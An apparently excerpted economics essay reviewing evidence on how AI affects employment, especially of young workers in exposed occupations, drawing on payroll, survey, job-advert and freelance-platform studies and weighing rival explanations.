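A 23-year-old accountant and a 45-year-old accountant have the same exposure score because it is based on a single task list for the occupation. The score therefore can't explain why their employment diverged. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they gain from practice. Recent graduates have mostly codified knowledge, while experienced accountants have both. However, tacit knowledge is not the same as work missing from the task list, so even clear evidence for this explanation would not show that unlisted work protects people.

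To test the explanation, the economists gave each occupation two ratings. The codified rating rises with the formal education a job requires and its O\*NET ratings for areas such as mathematics, law and analysing data. The tacit rating rises with the experience and on-the-job training required, and with mechanical knowledge, coaching others and resolving conflicts. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified ratings, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those with high tacit ratings.

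The first result is no longer statistically significant once the economists account for the share of graduates in each occupation. The codified rating is based largely on education, so the test can't separate AI's effect on codified knowledge from other trouble in the market for graduates. The result for experienced workers holds after the same adjustment. It shows that they did well in occupations where experience counts, which might have happened without AI.

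Adjusting for education also shrinks the main gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, in firms observed since 2018, young workers' employment fell by 18 points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates halved this gap to 9 points. In firms observed since 2021, the adjustment reduced it from 19 points to 6, too small to distinguish from zero. The adjusted figures are better if graduates have struggled for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, but if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect and the unadjusted figures are better.

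Among occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, employment of young people fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, which is some evidence against the schooling explanation. A similar split appears among workers up to the age of 30. Experience seems to protect workers in these occupations less than it protects graduates.

### Rival explanations

A general slowdown in hiring would also hurt young people most, because they are looking for a first job. Employers have hired and dismissed fewer people since 2022. In a post for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Rodgers and Kassens attribute young workers' difficulties to this "low-hire, low-fire" market. The slowdown could affect exposed occupations more because people tend to enter them later, after a degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a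 degree and among 18-to-21-year-olds, where this difference in timing matters less.

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same three economists argue that higher rates affect employment overall but do not explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Construction, for example, depends heavily on interest rates but has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates leaves the 18-point gap unchanged. But the sensitivity measure comes from rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rises affected office work.

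Remote work is another possible explanation for weak junior hiring, since firms may be reluctant to train beginners they rarely meet. Lambert and Schindler used data from online professional profiles and job adverts, and found that controlling for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with ADP's records and found that the link persisted. The results probably differ because the two teams used different data and defined junior workers differently.

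The most serious difficulty is the timing of the decline, which Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found began too early for ChatGPT to have started it. ADP's records show a similarly early decline for young workers. Their employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, lost that gain by November 2022, and has since fallen by about another 17 points.

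Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that a simple return to normal after the pandemic would have stopped in late 2022, when the gap was back at its earlier level. That is a good argument that something unusual has happened. But the relative decline was about 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT, so there is no sudden change that would point to AI as the cause. A longer trend affecting young office workers could have continued, with or without a contribution from AI.

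The best evidence that AI has played a role comes from how people use it in each occupation. The economists used Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations, which separates those that hand over a task from those in which Claude assists. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) in handing over tasks was associated with a fall of about 10 per cent in employment for workers aged 22 to 25, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Assistance was associated with slightly rising employment among people over 40. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this pattern, but the conversations do not show what employers did with the results.

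If AI is responsible, the pattern resembles Gans's example of the senior who supervises the software and no longer needs a junior. The two may have had the same job title, and the senior's part of the work survived. In many cases employers did not advertise the junior's job again, rather than reducing it to the tasks the software couldn't do.

### Denmark and the national surveys

Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbots' average effects on earnings and hours in Denmark were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked large surveys of chatbot use to official employment records and compared changes in earnings and hours between adopters and non-adopters, for both individuals and workplaces. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports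 the same for intensive users, workplaces that had invested heavily and early-career jobs.

Employers did reorganise tasks and create new ones, such as producing content with AI, checking its output and building it into other systems. Some adopters moved to better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful, but too few to raise average earnings. These changes are reinstatement on a small scale, and a study of only pay and headcount would have missed them.

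The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to, because the American gap is much smaller in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the two sources from 2022 to 2024, roughly the period that the Danish study covers. The figures are the growth in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations minus that in the least exposed fifth, in percentage points:

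| Sector | ADP | Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13 | −2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 | −21 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 | +25 |

The survey's overall figure is indistinguishable from zero. Part of the disagreement between the sources comes from the Census Bureau's revised population weights, especially in education, health and public administration. But the sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, so the fall there is probably real, whatever its cause. It is much less clear whether the fall extends to the whole economy. ADP's sample contains few very small firms, and some young people may have found work in start-ups that it doesn't cover.

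*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) also acknowledges that its estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices since the data improved. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* goes further, calling claims of harm to particular groups of workers premature. That was a fair warning about any single study, but it is harder to apply to professional services now that two sources show nearly the same fall.

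Dominski and Lee, as summarised by Lund and colleagues, found much larger effects across all ages in another national survey, the Current Population Survey. They rated occupations' exposure to successive generations of AI and compared late 2022 and early 2023 with the same months two years later. A 10-point increase in an occupation's exposure was associated with a fall of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points in employment and 0.31 fewer hours a week in the main job.

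The employment estimate looks too large. If it held between occupations, employment would have grown 17 to 26 points less in an occupation with 30 points more exposure than another. In ADP's records, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew only about 2 points less than average, over a longer period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found the Current Population Survey very noisy for small groups of workers.

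### A few tasks or most of them

None of these studies distinguishes occupations in which AI can do a little of every task from those in which it can do a few tasks completely. The model that Liu and colleagues applied to telephone operators implies that the difference should matter, because workers can shift their time to the remaining tasks. Three of the same economists helped test this idea on AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025).

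The study described in Kellogg Insight's *The AI Tidal Wave Doesn't Have to Drown Workers* used 58 million LinkedIn profiles from 2014 to 2023. The researchers used a language model to extract each firm's uses of AI from the profiles of people who build AI systems. They then measured how similar each use was in meaning to each O\*NET task of the firm's other employees. From this, they calculated the average exposure of each occupation's tasks at each firm and how far that exposure was concentrated in a few tasks.

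Suppose two jobs have ten tasks each and the same average exposure of 30 per cent. In the first, AI can do 30 per cent of every task. In the second, it can do three tasks completely and none of the other seven. The second worker can hand over those three tasks and spend the day on the rest, while the first has no unexposed tasks to move to.

Firms that adopt AI may already have been growing or shrinking, so Hampole and colleagues looked for differences in adoption unrelated to those trends. They used the universities from which each firm had traditionally hired. If those universities happened to start producing more AI graduates, the firm could adopt AI more cheaply. By this method, an increase of one standard deviation in an occupation's average exposure cut its share of the firm's employees by about 14.5 per cent over five years. The same increase in the concentration of exposure raised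 the share by about 7.5 per cent.

Murray's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *How artificial intelligence impacts the US labor market*, gives the first result as a fall of about 14 per cent when AI can do most of a job's tasks. The number comes from the paper's first version, in which Hampole and colleagues reported 14 and 8 per cent, but the wording is wrong. The estimate is for a rise in exposure of one standard deviation, which measures how much exposure varies between jobs, and a job whose exposure rises by that much may still have most of its tasks unexposed. The figure also refers to the occupation's share of the firm's employees. If a firm has 1,000 employees, 100 of them analysts, a fall of 14.5 per cent would leave about 85 analysts if the firm stayed the same size. Hampole and colleagues also estimate that AI exposure explains about 14 per cent of the variation in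 occupations' employment growth, which is a separate result.

Firms that adopted AI grew faster, and across the economy this growth nearly offset the job losses in exposed occupations. If average exposure and concentration both rise by one standard deviation, the 100 analysts become roughly 93. Murray reports that a large increase in AI use went with about 6 per cent more employment growth over five years, which would bring the number back to about 99. The best-paid occupations were the most exposed. Their employment within firms fell by about 3 per cent relative to the least exposed occupations, but their share of total employment rose slightly because firms using AI grew faster. Food service lost share, even though AI could do little of the work, because its employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly.

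The study by Hampole and colleagues is the closest test so far of the models in which a partly automated job survives, and on the whole it supports them. It also suggests how unlisted work could help workers. In the first of the two jobs above, AI can do 30 per cent of each of ten tasks. If that worker also has four unlisted tasks that AI can't do, average exposure falls to about 21 per cent and is less evenly spread across tasks. Both changes raise demand for the worker in this model. Hampole and colleagues did not test this effect, because their concentration measure covers only the tasks listed in O\*NET.

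They also did not measure how much it costs to split a job. A worker with seven unexposed tasks benefits from concentration if the firm keeps those tasks together, but the firm might divide them among lower-paid colleagues, as the theory of weak bundles predicts. The results show that concentration helped on average under the technology of the time.

That technology was mostly older machine learning, since the data end in 2023. These systems usually did one task, such as forecasting demand or flagging suspicious payments, and left workers plenty of others. Lawrence Schmidt, one of the economists, told Murray that generative AI could take on a wider range of tasks and leave fewer for people to move to. He says it is "the million-dollar question" whether the gains will last.

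### What employers ask for in adverts

Job adverts describe the work as well as the job title, so they can show whether employers keep a job but remove its exposed tasks. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, collected 752.6 million adverts that appeared on five Chinese recruitment platforms between January 2022 and June 2026. They used employers' own wording to build catalogues of 44,479 tasks and 20,721 requirements, such as licences and degrees. They scored each task by how far a language model could do it, and searched every advert for the tasks.

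Occupations made up mostly of exposed tasks lost their share of adverts quickly, while the exposed tasks themselves declined at about three-fifths of that rate. This can happen when other occupations include the same tasks. Suppose 100 adverts for clerks all ask for data entry and answering the phone, and 300 adverts for warehouse supervisors ask for data entry among other things. If clerks' adverts halve and supervisors' adverts stay the same, mentions of data entry fall only from 400 to 350, or by 12.5 per cent.

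Employers advertised fewer of the jobs that contained many exposed tasks, but the mix of tasks in the remaining adverts hardly changed. In the example, answering the phone disappears from 50 adverts along with data entry, whether or not a machine can answer the phone. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that automation removes the visible part of a job and leaves a smaller job.

Job adverts are limited evidence because employers reuse old ones, which could hide changes in the work, and because adverts cover only the posts that firms are trying to fill. The Chinese economy was also changing for other reasons, and Chen and colleagues say their results fit a business-cycle explanation as well as a technological one.

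Hampole and colleagues found that firms asked less often for skills related to the tasks their own AI could do. The decline was about 2 per cent for an increase of one standard deviation in a task's exposure, compared with 4.5 per cent in the first version of the paper. An effect of this size within firms that build AI could easily go undetected in an average of all Chinese employers.

Earlier vacancy research from China, reviewed by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, found that employers had begun to ask for more creativity and problem-solving and less documentation and design. This may partly reflect a change in whom employers will accept, not only a change in the work. Chen and colleagues separate requirements from tasks because employers may demand a better certificate when they have more applicants.

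The adverts also show that an average can hide large differences within an occupation. Basic bookkeeping makes up 68 per cent of the tasks in the worst-paid accountants' adverts and 49 per cent in the best-paid ones, which include more compliance and data analysis. The exposure score for production workers ranges from about 0.17 in the lowest wage band to 0.48 in the highest, because better-paid workers do more paperwork. Java developers' tasks, however, barely change with experience.

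### Freelance work

Clients can buy a single task from a freelancer without creating a job, so demand on freelance platforms should change quickly if AI can do the task. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for writing, translation and similar work on these platforms fell by 20 to 50 per cent.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, by researchers at OpenAI and the freelance platform Upwork, compares what people use ChatGPT for with what clients ask freelancers to do. Content writing accounts for 14.5 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations sampled and 1.3 per cent of Upwork's postings. Postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. Video and animation work, which is rarer in ChatGPT conversations, grew by about a third relative to the rest of the platform.

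In 43 of the 63 categories of work that the researchers could compare, work that was relatively common on ChatGPT lost share on Upwork, or work that was relatively rare gained it. In 14 of the other 20, clients asked for less of something that people also seldom did with ChatGPT. The fit is fairly loose, and ChatGPT users and Upwork clients are not the same people, since someone who would never have hired a writer may still ask ChatGPT for a poem.

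The researchers also studied how clients combine tasks. They compared postings in which clients sought AI skills or tools, or someone to improve AI output, with other postings in the same category and month. The AI-related postings contained only slightly more tasks, but they more often paired tasks that clients had seldom requested together before generative AI. Their fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent larger. One project might now combine writing a script, generating a video and running the advertising campaign, for which a client once hired three people.

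The larger budgets help freelancers who can do the combined work, but not necessarily the writer who used to be hired for one part of it. One budget of $1,520 is more than one of $1,000 but less than three of $1,000. The budgets may also be higher because businesses with more money are quicker to ask for AI work. OpenAI and Upwork both benefit if AI seems to create larger projects. Their figures also show what clients offered, not what freelancers earned.

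### The American labour market in late 2026

Economy-wide data show weak hiring but no wave of job losses. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) describes stalled hiring and an unemployment rate of 4.0 per cent, which is low by historical standards.

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). This averages about 5,000 a month, compared with well over a million total US layoffs in an ordinary month. The bank thinks AI is reducing jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the earlier trend would suggest, though laid-off designers are unlikely to get those jobs.

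The count relies on companies' own explanations, which may overstate or understate AI's role. More importantly, it leaves out reduced hiring, which is how employment of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen in ADP's records. The accounting firm that now hires three new graduates a year instead of four would not be counted.

### Changes inside a job

Payroll data can't show whether work missing from O\*NET's task lists protected anyone from displacement, because a payroll record contains a person, an employer, a job title and a wage, but not the tasks the person did. ADP converts the title into an occupation, which researchers then match to an exposure score based on O\*NET's tasks. About 30 per cent of the workers in the sample had no title in their records, and the researchers filled the gaps where they could from the same person's other months.

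Payroll records can miss changes in the tasks that make up a job. For example, three customer service agents at different firms might have the same title and perhaps the same pay, so they look identical in the records. But one now spends all day with angry customers because a chatbot takes the simple calls, another does the same work as before, and the third checks transcripts of calls that software has answered. If the third agent's firm changes the title to "conversation quality analyst", the records will show a customer service job lost and another job gained, although the same person still works there.

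Humlum and Vestergaard identified new tasks by asking workers about them in surveys. In RFBerlin's summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum warns that anyone who looks only at headline employment and wage figures will miss the changes already under way. Such surveys could also ask how much time people spend on work their job descriptions don't mention.

With that information, economists could test whether unlisted work saves jobs. If it does, occupations with more unlisted work should lose fewer jobs than others with the same exposure score. Existing studies average occupations with the same score together.

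Age is a poor proxy for how much unlisted work a person does. Experienced workers probably do more of it than beginners, but they also have more expertise, more clients who know them and often more legal protection against dismissal, any of which could explain why firms kept them.
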